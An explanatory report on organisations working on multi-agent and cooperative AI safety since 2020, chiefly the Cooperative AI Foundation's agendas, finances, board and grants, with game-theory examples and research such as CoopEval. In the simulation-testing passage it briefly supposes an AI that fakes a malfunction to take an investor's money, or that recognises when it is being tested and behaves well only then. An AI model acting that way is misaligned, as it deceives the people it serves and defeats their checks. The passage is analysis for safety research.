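# Organisations for multi-agent and cooperative AI safety since 2020 and how they fared

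## What was multi-agent AI safety meant to be, and which organisations took it up?

Multi-agent AI safety is the study of harms that arise when several AI systems interact, even if each would be safe alone. It developed alongside AI alignment, the effort to make an AI system do what some person or institution wants. Alignment researchers mostly modelled one system acting on behalf of one person or organisation, called the principal. Around 2019 and 2020, several researchers argued that this model was too simple, because there would probably be many powerful AI systems, with owners who want different things. The result might be what the field calls a multipolar scenario, in which many powerful AI systems or their owners coexist and none dominates.

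Cooperative AI is a closely related field that studies AI systems' ability to cooperate with each other and with people, and to help people cooperate. It shares much of its theory and many of its researchers with multi-agent AI safety, but the two subjects overlap only partly. Research on cooperation can aim to make traffic smoother, for example, rather than to prevent a catastrophe. And some multi-agent harms come from AI systems that cooperate too well, as when rival firms' pricing algorithms settle on high prices without any agreement between the firms.

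### Two obedient negotiators

Suppose two companies must agree how to divide the profits of a joint project, and each sends an AI negotiator that can hold firm or give way. The table shows what the companies earn in millions of pounds, with company A's share first. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses the same numbers for the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

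| | B gives way | B holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| A gives way | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| A holds firm | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Holding firm earns £1.5 million instead of £1 million if the other side gives way, but nothing instead of £0.5 million if the other side also holds firm. Suppose both companies think there is a 60% chance that the other will give way. Holding firm then earns an average of £0.9 million (1.5 × 0.6), while giving way earns £0.8 million (1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4). Both companies therefore order their negotiators to hold firm, and both negotiators obey, so there is no deal and the companies miss out on the combined £2 million that any deal would have brought them.

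Neither AI in this story is misaligned. Anyone who tested either negotiator separately, against an opponent who gives in easily, would find it obedient and profitable, because the loss appears only when the two negotiate with each other.

Companies can lose out even when their negotiators are not over-optimistic. Chicken has three Nash equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. In two of them, one side holds firm and the other gives way. In the third, each side chooses at random, here with even odds, so the negotiators deadlock one time in four and each company earns 0.75 on average. If they could agree to toss a coin for the larger share and trust each other to respect the result, they would never deadlock and each company would earn 1 on average.

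Talking may not be enough for the drivers to coordinate. Dafoe and colleagues point out that when one driver announces that they will go straight, the other can pretend not to hear or believe it. A binding commitment works better, because if one driver cannot swerve, the other's best response is to swerve. But if both drivers commit to going straight at the same time, they crash.

Game theorists call this a mixed-motive setting, meaning that the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both companies want a deal but disagree about which one. Most of the organisations' research concerns such settings.

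Human negotiators deadlock too, and either side can always end the deadlock by accepting the smaller share, so it is fair to ask what this problem has to do with AI. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) presents an optimistic and a pessimistic view. On the optimistic view, people whose AI systems do what they want can coordinate by ordinary means, as governments did when they agreed in 1987 to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. On the pessimistic view, machines will interact too quickly and too broadly for those means to work. The paper's example is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which arose from the trading algorithms of competing firms.

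Neither analogy settles much. The ozone treaty came fourteen years after the scientific discovery behind it, and a response that slow would be little help in a dispute between machines. The flash crash shows that interacting algorithms can surprise their owners, but not that they could end civilisation. Critch and Krueger declined to forecast which view would prove right. They argued that it is wise to solve the technical problems before anyone urgently needs the solutions. A reader can accept that as a precaution while thinking the disaster unlikely.

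### Three research agendas

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, by Jesse Clifton, was the earliest of the agendas behind the organisations' work. The Effective Altruism Foundation, the parent body of the Center on Long-Term Risk, first issued it in December 2019, and it now circulates as the centre's agenda. Clifton defined transformative AI as AI that brings a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted to prevent destructive conflict, coercion and lasting social dilemmas among the actors who have such AI.

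He took much of his theory from political scientists who study why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would. In one of his examples, two countries dispute a territory worth *d*. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would cost each side *c*. War is then worth *pd* − *c* to the first country and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* to the second. If both trust the same estimate of *p*, they can instead draw lots with those odds, like the coin toss in the negotiation but with a weighted coin, and each saves *c*. Clifton thought such a bargain was most likely to fail because the parties might be unable to commit to the result, or because each might hold private information that it has reason to misstate.

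Clifton therefore asked for research on how AI systems could make credible commitments, perhaps by inspecting each other's workings, and how they could bargain without destructive conflict. The bargaining questions later led to work on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents handle a conflict that leave every party at least as well off, however they would have played. He also wanted studies of how current training methods affect the way agents behave towards each other, and how people negotiate with AI help. He recognised that the research could backfire, because better tools for commitment also make threats more credible and could start a "commitment race" in which each side hurries to bind itself before the other does.

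The Center on Long-Term Risk had an unusual motive for this agenda, because it exists to reduce s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a very large scale. It considers some of the largest s-risks to be those in which agents cause suffering deliberately, for example when a powerful agent carries out a threat. The centre also held that more cooperative AI is valuable to anyone who cares about the long-run future, and it named the other two agendas as examples of work with different motives.

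Critch and Krueger's ARCHES, dated June 2020, is about human extinction. Andrew Critch was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and David Krueger at the Montreal institute Mila. They classified delegation by the number of people and AI systems involved. They called one person delegating to one system single/single delegation, and many people delegating to many systems multi/multi. Most technical safety research, they wrote, had dealt with the single/single case, which they did not expect to last. They argued that as soon as someone can delegate effectively to a powerful system, other people will want a share in controlling it, its makers will want to sell copies, and competitors will want to build their own. They called this the multiplicity thesis.

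In one of their scenarios, no single group builds the system that causes a disaster. One group deploys a powerful system that lacks some key ability. Around the same time, another group releases an open-source algorithm. The deployed system picks it up, and people can no longer stop the combined system.

Critch and Krueger then described 29 research directions, each with a note on how it might do harm. Twelve concern single/single delegation. Only four concern multi/multi delegation, including learning to respect the unwritten terms of a social contract and deciding which AI developers need outside oversight. The rest fall in between and include methods for a committee to share control of one system. They set no priorities among the 29.

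*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* followed in December 2020. Seven of its eight authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the lead author, Allan Dafoe, was then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper called for a new field within AI research, organised around four things that cooperation needs: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions such as norms and contracts. It distinguished alignment, a "vertical" problem between a principal and its machine, from cooperative AI, which deals with the "horizontal" problem between several principals and takes their preferences as given.

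Dafoe and colleagues complained that the celebrated successes of multi-agent research were in games like chess, Go and two-player poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss and there is nothing to cooperate about. In a rough keyword count, 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on such games of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers. Dafoe and colleagues wanted more work on mixed-motive games, much of it in multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI agents train by trial and error in a shared environment.

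Dafoe and colleagues acknowledged that skill at cooperation also helps cartels, and that an agent that understands others well can deceive them. They hypothesised that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill will usually do more good than harm, partly because gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone has them. The negotiation above is an awkward case for the claim about cancelling out, because two negotiators with equal power to commit can deadlock. Dafoe and colleagues themselves thought the argument was strongest where coercion only moves wealth around without destroying any.

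They had written the paper for the first Cooperative AI workshop, which Graepel, Amodei and seven colleagues held on 12 December 2020 at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The speakers included James Fearon, the political scientist whose account of war Clifton had drawn on. Six of the nine organisers then wrote a comment for *Nature*, which appeared in May 2021. According to the University of Waterloo's summary (2021), *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature*, their central claim was that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. This claim matters because dedicated funding would achieve little if ordinary progress in AI produced cooperative systems anyway. The comment also announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, which had money for this purpose.

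### The five organisations

Only two of the five organisations in this history are new. The Cooperative AI Foundation dates from 2021, and Encultured AI announced itself in 2022. The Center on Long-Term Risk, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and DeepMind all existed before the agendas.

The foundation grew most directly out of the agenda in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which inspired its work, according to GovAI, as Dafoe's former centre is now known. It began with a $15 million commitment from a Swiss non-profit. Much of its work is field-building, or spending on courses, fellowships, events and grants to bring researchers into the subject. It was incorporated on 30 June 2021, according to Companies House, the British company register, and the Charity Commission registered it as a charity in December 2022.

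Critch founded Encultured AI with Nick Hay. In August 2022 the company announced that it would build a video game as a testbed, a simulated setting where people can try out AI behaviour and score it. Its founding year is slightly uncertain, since the jobs board of Protocol Labs, a technology network, gives 2021. LessWrong's *Encultured AI (org)* describes it as a for-profit public benefit corporation, an American type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

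The Center on Long-Term Risk opened in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute and took its present name in March 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk*.

| Organisation | Founded | Legal form | Source of money | Place of multi-agent work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Foundation | 2021 | English company limited by guarantee; charity since 2022 | Macroscopic Ventures, formerly the Center for Emerging Risk Research | The whole mission |
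| Encultured AI | 2021 (announced 2022) | For-profit public benefit corporation, California-based | Private investors | One strand: the game was to test both alignment and cooperation |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 2013 | Research institute within the Effective Altruism Foundation | Grants and donations, including over $1.2 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022 | The main strand of research, as a means of reducing s-risks |
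| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 2016 | Research centre of the University of California, Berkeley | Grants, including about $12 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendation in 2021 | One strand |
| DeepMind | 2010 | Company, owned by Google's parent | Its owner | One strand |

### Four measures

Nobody can observe a catastrophe that multi-agent research prevented, so these organisations can only be judged by indirect measures. For at least some of the five, information is available on money, staff, research output, and use of their work by others.

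Funding figures show how much a funder was willing to commit and roughly when, but they are a poor guide to work done. In 2022 the Cooperative AI Foundation took in £2.42 million and spent £91,510, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*. For older organisations, it is also hard to tell how much of the money was for multi-agent work. Good Ventures (2021), the foundation that made the Berkeley grant, gives the grant's purpose as research and student training on potential risks from advanced AI in general, with no separate sum for multi-agent work.

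Staff numbers are better evidence of what an organisation can do in a given year, and a run of departures is often the earliest sign that it is changing direction. But a grant-maker can support many researchers with few employees, and people in this field hold several posts at once. Dafoe and Thore Graepel, for instance, are listed as trustees of the Cooperative AI Foundation and as employees of DeepMind.

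Research output means papers, software and testbeds. It shows what people worked on, which may differ from what a mission statement promised, but it can be hard to credit to one organisation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is a large report published by the foundation. It has 44 authors, several times the number of the foundation's own staff, and some of them come from other organisations in the table. Counting papers also gives minor and major results the same weight.

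Use by others comes closest to the purpose of the work. It includes other researchers building on a paper, a laboratory running its models through a testbed, or a company changing how its AI agents negotiate. It is also the slowest of the four to appear and the easiest to miss, since companies seldom publish what they test in private. Citations are an imperfect guide, because a paper may be cited out of courtesy without being used. The Cooperative AI Foundation says it gives priority to improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer, so five years of little visible use would count only weakly against such a programme. It would count more against a company that needed players for its game.

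## Who pays for the Cooperative AI Foundation, and who runs it?

Almost all of the Cooperative AI Foundation's money comes from Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit that promised it $15 million in 2021. The donor began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research and became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, before taking its current name. According to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* (2023), it had assets of around $200 million in July 2022. In a statement on the foundation's 2021 launch page, the donor described its purpose as supporting research on how to improve the lives of future generations.

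### One commitment or two?

The foundation's accounts give a different figure. Its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* records income of £1.95 million as that year's instalment of a four-year, £8.95 million commitment from Polaris. The *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* records $3.0 million as the 2024 instalment of a four-year, $11.4 million commitment from Macroscopic. These are almost certainly the same commitment in two currencies, since £8.95 million was worth $11.4 million at the exchange rate of late 2023.

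The $11.4 million is probably part of the original $15 million rather than an addition to it, but the trustees never linked the two figures in these accounts. The Cooperative AI Foundation's job notice, *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), still gave its backing as $15 million, whereas two separate commitments would have totalled $26.4 million. However, the notice was describing how the foundation began, so it might have left out later commitments. The payments are also consistent with a single commitment, since the foundation recorded £6.73 million (a little over $8 million) in grants received between July 2022 and the end of 2024, and so had not yet used up the original $15 million.

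They also gave no start date for the four years, but the period includes both 2023 and 2024, so with yearly instalments it must finish by the end of 2026.

### Income, spending and reserves

The table combines income and spending from the Charity Commission's register with details from the notes to the accounts. Its first column covers only six months because the foundation moved its financial year-end from June to December, as Companies House's *Filing history for COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION (13485176)* shows. The foundation has since filed accounts for 2025, according to the company listing *COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, but the register's financial history stops at 2024.

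| | July–December 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £2.42m | £1.97m | £2.37m |
| Total spending | £91,510 | £2.35m | £1.73m |
| Grants to others | £12,750 | £1.81m | £1.03m |
| All other spending | £78,760 | £0.53m | £0.70m |
| Reserves at end of period | £2.46m | £2.08m | £2.72m |
| Cash at end of period | £0.20m | £3.61m | £3.96m |
| Average number of employees | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pay costs | £41,197 | £165,473 | £381,545 |

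Spending rose sharply in 2023 and then fell by a quarter, but the foundation was not shrinking. It records a grant as spending in the year it makes the offer, unless the offer has conditions that the recipient has yet to meet. If it offers a university £300,000 over three years, the full amount counts as spending in the first year. Recorded spending therefore rises in a year with many new offers and falls when there are fewer, even if the foundation pays out just as much cash.

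Non-grant spending is a better guide to the size of the operation, and it grew by about a third in 2024. That figure includes currency movements, on which the foundation lost £75,637 in 2023 and gained £38,918 in 2024. Without them, the rise was about 60%.

The timing of entries also explains how the foundation could run a deficit of £374,531 in 2023 while its bank balance rose by £3.4 million. About £2.26 million of the income it recorded for 2022 did not arrive until 2023. At the end of 2023 it also had about £1.5 million on its books as "accruals and deferred income", which would cover both grants it had promised but not yet paid and any donor money that had come early, though the accounts do not give separate figures for the two.

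Polaris provided 98.9% of the foundation's income in 2023 and almost certainly nearly all of it in 2024. In 2023 the foundation also received £21,393 in event funding and £924 in interest. In 2024 grants made up 99.7% of income, and their total of £2.36 million matches Polaris's $3.0 million at the year's exchange rate.

The foundation relies heavily on Macroscopic but receives only a small share of the donor's giving. Macroscopic gave away about $30 million in 2025, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* (2026), so an instalment like that of 2024 would be a tenth of one year's giving. In its profile on the jobs site Idealist, *Macroscopic Ventures*, the donor says its grants and investments together come to up to $100 million a year and lists cooperative AI among the subjects it funds. Macroscopic can plainly afford to continue, but the foundation could lose its support if the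 donor changes its mind about what is worth funding.

If that happened, the foundation would have time to look for another funder. Its reserves of £2.72 million at the end of 2024 would have lasted about nineteen months at that year's rate of spending, or nearly four years if it had stopped offering grants. Those reserves exclude grants it had already offered unconditionally, which it counts as spent when it makes the offer. The trustees' policy is to hold at least three months of general operating costs, which they put at about £150,000. They had eighteen times that, which they described as "way in excess" of the policy.

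Lack of money does not seem to have limited grant-making in 2024. The trustees had expected to commit up to £1.57 million to new research that year if enough good proposals came in, but committed £1.03 million.

The foundation also keeps its reserves in cash and says it does not use interest-bearing accounts. A £3.6 million deposit at 4%, which was below the Bank of England's base rate throughout 2024, would have earned £144,000 in a year, almost as much as the three-month minimum.

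### Staff and leaders

Pay costs more than doubled in 2024, although the average number of employees rose only from five to six. One reason is that the managing director, who joined in November 2023, was on the payroll for all of 2024. Nobody earned more than £60,000 in 2023, but one employee earned between £90,000 and £100,000 in 2024.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's staff has grown since then. By May 2026 its website listed eleven people, five of them with "research" in their job titles, so it now does a fair amount of research itself as well as funding other people's. At the 2024 average cost of about £64,000 each, eleven employees would cost about £700,000 a year. That would bring spending other than grants to around £1 million, and the foundation's 2024 reserves would then last less than three years without any new grants.

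All of them work remotely, from Britain, Sweden, the Netherlands and France. The foundation shares its registered address in Exeter with the accountancy firm that audits it.

Until October 2026 the foundation had no chief executive. Lewis Hammond, the lead author of *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, was acting executive director for part of 2023. After the chief operating officer left in May 2023, the foundation changed how it was run. Hammond became research director, David Norman joined as managing director in November, and the two led the foundation together for almost three years.

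The trustees set the strategy and the budget, and they have tightened their control over grants. According to the 2023 accounts, the executive team could approve a grant of up to £200,000 without them. In the 2024 accounts, the limit was £50,000. Every university that received money in those two years got more than £50,000, so under the newer rule the trustees would have had to approve practically all of the foundation's academic grants.

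### The board

The launch page named five prospective trustees, and all five were still serving at the end of 2024. Allan Dafoe of DeepMind was the chair. The others were Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer; Gillian Hadfield, now a professor at Johns Hopkins University; Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic; and Ruairí Donnelly, who in 2021 also chaired the board of the Center on Long-Term Risk.

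Most of the changes came in 2025:

- On 1 March, Amodei resigned.
- On 15 May, Hadfield took over as chair. Dafoe gave up the chair but remained a trustee. Audrey Tang, who had been Taiwan's first digital minister, joined the same day.
- On 6 June, Donnelly resigned and Jesse Clifton joined.
- On 2 October, Thore Graepel joined. As Norman and Hammond (2025), in *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*, explained, he had recently returned to Google DeepMind to lead a team on what may follow the arrival of human-level AI.

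It is unclear whether Horvitz is still on the board. Endole's company-data page, *Cooperative Ai Foundation*, still listed him as a director in November 2025. By May 2026 he was missing from the trustees in OpenCharities' *Cooperative Ai Foundation*, which draws on the charity register, but the foundation's own website still listed him at about the same time, so one of those two lists was out of date.

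The foundation welcomed Tang in *Audrey Tang Joins Board of Trustees* and gave Graepel a similar notice, but its list of news items for 2025 includes nothing about Clifton's arrival or the two resignations. The filings give no reasons for the resignations. They may have been routine, since Amodei and Donnelly had each served for nearly four years and the trustees had been planning since 2023 to recruit new members.

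The board's make-up did change. Three of the five trustees listed by OpenCharities now work for organisations with an interest in the foundation's work. Clifton works for Macroscopic, its main donor, and Dafoe and Graepel work for Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose AI agents it wants to make safer. Such trustees are useful to a charity that hopes AI laboratories will take up its research, but they would be in a more awkward position if it wanted to criticise Google's agents in public.

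### The donor, the foundation and the Center on Long-Term Risk

Clifton wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda. According to its accounts, the centre made him executive director in August 2023. He has since become a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic and a trustee of both the foundation and the centre. He was connected with the foundation before he joined its board. When he spoke at its seminar in March 2022, the Cooperative AI Foundation listed both the centre and itself as his affiliations.

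Several other people have moved among the three, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* and the filings at Companies House show.

| Person | Macroscopic Ventures | Cooperative AI Foundation | Center on Long-Term Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jesse Clifton | Grantmaking officer | Trustee since June 2025 | Former executive director; trustee |
| Jonas Vollmer | Co-founder and former co-leader | None listed | Co-founder and former co-executive director; adviser |
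| Lewis Hammond | None listed | Research director | Summer research fellow, 2021 |
| Amrit Sidhu-Brar | None listed | Company secretary until November 2022 | Former director of operations; adviser |

The centre also has advisory and financial ties to the donor and the foundation. Its staff began advising the donor on grants in 2021, the year of the $15 million commitment, though it is not clear whether they had any part in that commitment. The donor also funds the centre, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* (2026) lists Macroscopic among its institutional funders. The foundation has paid for work at the centre too. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) lists a grant of £74,344 to Mia Taylor, a researcher at the centre who is now one of its trustees. Under the £50,000 rule, the board had to approve that grant. Clifton joined the board in the same year, and the published documents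 do not show whether he took part in the decision.

There is no sign that the foundation exists to pass Macroscopic's money on to friends. It recorded £2.84 million in grants for 2023 and 2024, most of it to American universities and none to the centre, and reported no transactions with related parties in either year. Clifton has one vote on a board of at least five, and English law requires trustees to act in their charity's interests, whoever employs them. The Charity Commission records that the foundation has a policy on trustees' conflicts of interest.

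A donor that supplies 99% of a charity's income hardly needs a vote to influence it, though. The foundation's staff and trustees know who pays, and they will probably avoid plans that Macroscopic would dislike without being told to. Such influence would not appear in accounts or minutes, so the absence of evidence for it means little. But it may rarely matter here, because people who have worked in the same few organisations are likely to agree on most things anyway.

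The donor, the foundation and the centre all treat conflict between AI systems as a serious risk that too few people study. The same people shaped all three, so their agreement does not amount to three independent judgements, which is a good reason for caution about the field as a whole.

Macroscopic also invested in Anthropic's first two main funding rounds, according to the EA Forum, and Anthropic's chief executive sat on the foundation's board until March 2025. A donor that has invested in an AI company has at least some interest in how researchers portray that company's products. It is not clear whether Macroscopic still owns the shares.

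### The first chief executive

In spring 2026 the foundation advertised for its first chief executive. It wrote in the advertisement that advanced AI agents were entering society much sooner than it had expected, and that its activities, its research priorities and its understanding of what cooperative AI means "may need to evolve" as a result.

The Cooperative AI Foundation planned for the long term, and much of its work is field-building. A doctoral student who starts in 2026 will probably finish around 2030. If AI agents are already bargaining with one another on a large scale by then, the student's results may come too late to influence how companies design them. The foundation could fund quicker work, such as tests of existing agents, but others are more likely to do that work anyway, and the foundation's stated aim is to support research that would not otherwise happen.

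According to the notice, the candidate also had to be able to raise money and build "a diversified funding base". This was urgent because the four-year commitment was due to run out by the end of 2026. The salary range was £90,000 to £140,000.

*CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) announced on 8 September that the trustees had chosen Brigit Goebelbecker as chief executive, starting in October. Goebelbecker came from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, where she spent two years on strategy while it grew from dozens of staff to hundreds. Before that, she helped launch a cybersecurity programme for New York City worth more than $100 million. Her experience is in building organisations and working with governments rather than in multi-agent research. For that, the foundation still has Hammond as research director. The announcement did not mention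 Norman, the managing director, so it is unclear how his job will change.

Hadfield said in the announcement that this was the moment for the foundation to "accelerate and scale its efforts", which will need more money. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offered up to $10 million from the foundation and those three partners for research on the risks of interacting AI agents. That money is for researchers and institutions that apply. Unless part of it also covers the foundation's running costs, Goebelbecker still has to persuade Macroscopic to keep paying the staff after its four years of funding end, or find another funder.

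## What has the Cooperative AI Foundation's money produced?

The Cooperative AI Foundation has spent most of Macroscopic's money on research grants. It described the first 12 on its website, and in July 2025 it listed five more and mentioned another four that it had yet to describe. The 17 published grants total about $3.7 million at rough exchange rates.

| First year of grant | Grants | Approximate total | Largest |
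|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2 | $0.7m | Carnegie Mellon, $500,000 |
| 2023 | 5 | $0.9m | Washington and Berkeley, $450,000 |
| 2024 | 7 | $1.9m | Stanford, $500,000 |
| 2025 (to July) | 3, plus 4 not yet described | $0.2m for the 3 | Center on Long-Term Risk, £74,344 |

More than four-fifths of this money went to American universities. The two grants made in 2021 were for game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning. Since 2023 the largest share, about $1.2 million, has gone to research on how language models negotiate, cooperate and form norms. Another $0.9 million, approximately, has gone to work that involves people more directly, such as studies of how they judge whether someone is helping or hindering, and how AI might help groups make decisions. Two small grants, totalling about $100,000, concern coercion and international security.

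Ariel Procaccia's project at Harvard, for example, studies how one AI system should act for many people who want different things. One of its methods picks the course of action with the largest product of everyone's utilities (numbers for how much each person values each outcome). If one person's numbers all double, every product doubles and the ranking stays the same, so nobody has to decide whether one person's preferences are stronger than another's.

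### The lab at Carnegie Mellon

The largest early grant, which ran from 2021 to 2025, helped Vincent Conitzer set up the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University. The lab studies how game theory changes when the players are machines. For example, people can run a copy of an AI system to find out what it will do, which they cannot do with a human.

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, worked out when simulating another player helps. In their main example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting a company's AI manage it. If the AI is honest, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and the company split equally. But the company could instead have told the AI to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. Alice expects this and leaves her money in the bank, so neither side gains.

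Now suppose the company shares some of the AI's code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to test what the AI will do. If she always paid for the test, the company would always be honest. But then the test would be a waste of money and Alice would be tempted to skip it, which would tempt the company to cheat. There is an equilibrium in which both sides choose partly at random:

- Alice tests the AI five times in six and trusts it blindly the other time. The company earns $25,000 by being honest. Cheating succeeds one time in six and brings in $150,000, which is also $25,000 on average, so the company has no reason to cheat more often.
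- The company cheats 7% of the time. When it does, the test saves Alice $100,000, so the test is worth $7,000 to her on average, which is exactly what it costs.

Compared with leaving the money in the bank, Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company $25,000. The old outcome, in which Alice walks away because she expects to be cheated, is still possible.

If the test were cheaper, the company would cheat less. Alice would not test more often, because how often she tests depends on what the company stands to gain, which has not changed. If the test cost $1,000, the company would cheat only 1% of the time. If it cost more than $20,000, Alice would be better off leaving her money in the bank.

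Kovařík and colleagues proved that simulation makes better outcomes possible for both sides in a broad class of trust games like this one. In games of pure conflict, it helps only the player who runs the simulation, and it can harm both players if their cooperation depends on one of them keeping something private. All these results assume that the AI cannot tell when someone is testing it, or cannot act on that knowledge. An AI that recognised the test could behave well during it and steal the money later, in which case Alice would have wasted her $7,000.

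The lab's later work includes *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which had six language models play each other in four social dilemmas, games where selfish play leaves everyone worse off than cooperation would. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, the best known of these games, each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns nothing. A player therefore earns more by defecting whatever the other does, and the models nearly always defected.

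The experiment then changed the rules in ways that should make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player. One change let the players agree to a contract, for example one requiring anyone who defects to pay the other player 2. Under that contract, a player facing a cooperator earns 2 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting. The amounts are the same against a defector, because a player who cooperates receives the payment.

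Another change added a mediator that plays for anyone who delegates to it. The mediator might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. Delegating then never earns less than defecting, and earns more if the other player also delegates. The remaining changes were repeated play with the same partner and a reputation system, in which players keep changing partners but can see how each new one has behaved.

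In theory, all of these can sustain full cooperation, but the models used some much better than others. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* gives the average scores on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (full cooperation).

| Change to the game | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.072 |
| Reputation, with the records of past partners too | 0.227 |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record only | 0.321 |
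| Repeated play | 0.587 |
| Mediator | 0.695 |
| Contract | 0.801 |

Tewolde suggested that contracts did well because they make the new incentives explicit, whereas models have to interpret a reputation. That would explain why models did worse when given more of the record. When strategies that earned more became more common over time, the scores for repeated play, mediators and contracts all rose above 0.99. With the rules unchanged, the score fell to 0.021.

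These results are useful to anyone designing a marketplace for AI agents, but they leave out a hard part of the problem, because in the experiment the software enforces every contract and the mediator always keeps its word. The two negotiators at the start of this history deadlocked partly because they had no such help. Tewolde also warned that rules that help agents cooperate may also help them collude, and that the ranking might change with other versions of each rule, since the experiment tried only one or two of each.

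It is hard to say how much of this work the foundation's money caused. Conitzer was already an established researcher, but the grant helped create his lab. *CoopEval* came out after the grant's listed period and also involved researchers in Toronto, Zurich and Tübingen. The foundation also supported the paper through its fellowship for Tewolde, a doctoral student in the lab.

### Three grants from 350 applications

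In 2024 the foundation opened its grants to applications, with four deadlines between January and October. According to its accounts, it received just over 350 applications and approved three, a success rate of under 1%, for a total of £657,000. Two more projects, worth about £170,000 together, were awaiting a decision on revised proposals. Approving both would have raised the rate to 1.4%.

Judging by the payments in the accounts, the three grants went to the universities of Michigan, Washington and Harvard. The Michigan project is developing ways to measure how cooperative an AI agent is, based on both its results and its regard for others. The Washington project studies how norms arise among self-interested agents, for example when they share a limited resource. The Harvard project is about using AI to help negotiators in humanitarian crises, and will test the method with people who do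 that work.

A rate this low wastes a lot of applicants' time. If each application took a week to write, the unsuccessful ones took more than six years of work in total. The foundation had money to spare that year, so either few of the proposals were good, or many were good but on the wrong subject.

The changes for 2025 suggest that proposals on the wrong subject were a large part of the problem. In *Research Grants 2025*, the Cooperative AI Foundation narrowed its list of subjects and added guidelines that it said covered most of the reasons for rejection. It ruled out most work on aligning one AI system with one person. It also discouraged research on agents that all share the same goal, narrow applications such as coordination between self-driving cars, and anything commercially valuable enough to attract other funding. It gave top priority to understanding and measuring the abilities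 and tendencies that affect whether AI systems cooperate.

Applicants now began with a two-page outline, and the foundation invited only a few to write a full proposal. It also added an early-career track for one-person projects of up to a year and £100,000. Applications to this track are judged on the benefit to the researcher's career as well as on the project. The trustees hoped to fund more and better projects while wasting less of applicants' time. The drawback was that people rejected at the first stage would generally get no feedback.

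Caltech's *Cooperative AI Research Grants 2025* gives the deadline for outlines as 18 January 2025. By July the foundation had made at least seven grants that year, up from three, including four it had yet to describe. The three it described were small. One was its first early-career grant, worth about £50,000, to Sophia Hatz at Uppsala University, who is developing ways to measure how well AI systems can coerce others. The foundation did not say how many people had applied, so it is unclear whether the success rate improved.

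The 2026 round was the joint $10 million call. The Cooperative AI Foundation set the deadline for 9 August and expected to announce the awards in the autumn.

### The Concordia Contest

The foundation has also paid for two public contests at NeurIPS. It gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $134,175 for the first, in 2023, and 117 teams made 672 submissions. Entrants used reinforcement learning to train agents in Melting Pot, a set of simulated mixed-motive settings, and the organisers tested how well the agents cooperated with partners they had not encountered in training. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi et al., 2024) describes the design and results.

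The second, the Concordia Contest of 2024, moved from reinforcement learning to language models. It used Concordia, DeepMind's software for social simulations in text. A language model acts as game master, as in a tabletop role-playing game. It describes the scene, the agents say what they want to do, and it decides what happens. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest*, the organisers offered $10,000 in prizes and up to $50,000 in computing credits for entrants from under-represented groups.

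There were five kinds of setting. In one, merchants haggled over the price of fruit. In another, workers decided whether to strike. Wages would rise for everyone if enough of them struck, but each would rather keep working while the others lost pay. The other three involved friends choosing a pub, villages forming an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show.

Every agent ran on the same language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that richer teams could not buy an advantage. The teams wrote the code that controlled what their agent remembered and how it reasoned before acting. For the main test, the organisers used versions of the settings that the teams had not seen. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of test. In one, copies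 of a team's agent made up most of the group, which showed whether they could keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar agents joined. In the other, the team's agent was in the minority and had to fit in with the habits of the others.

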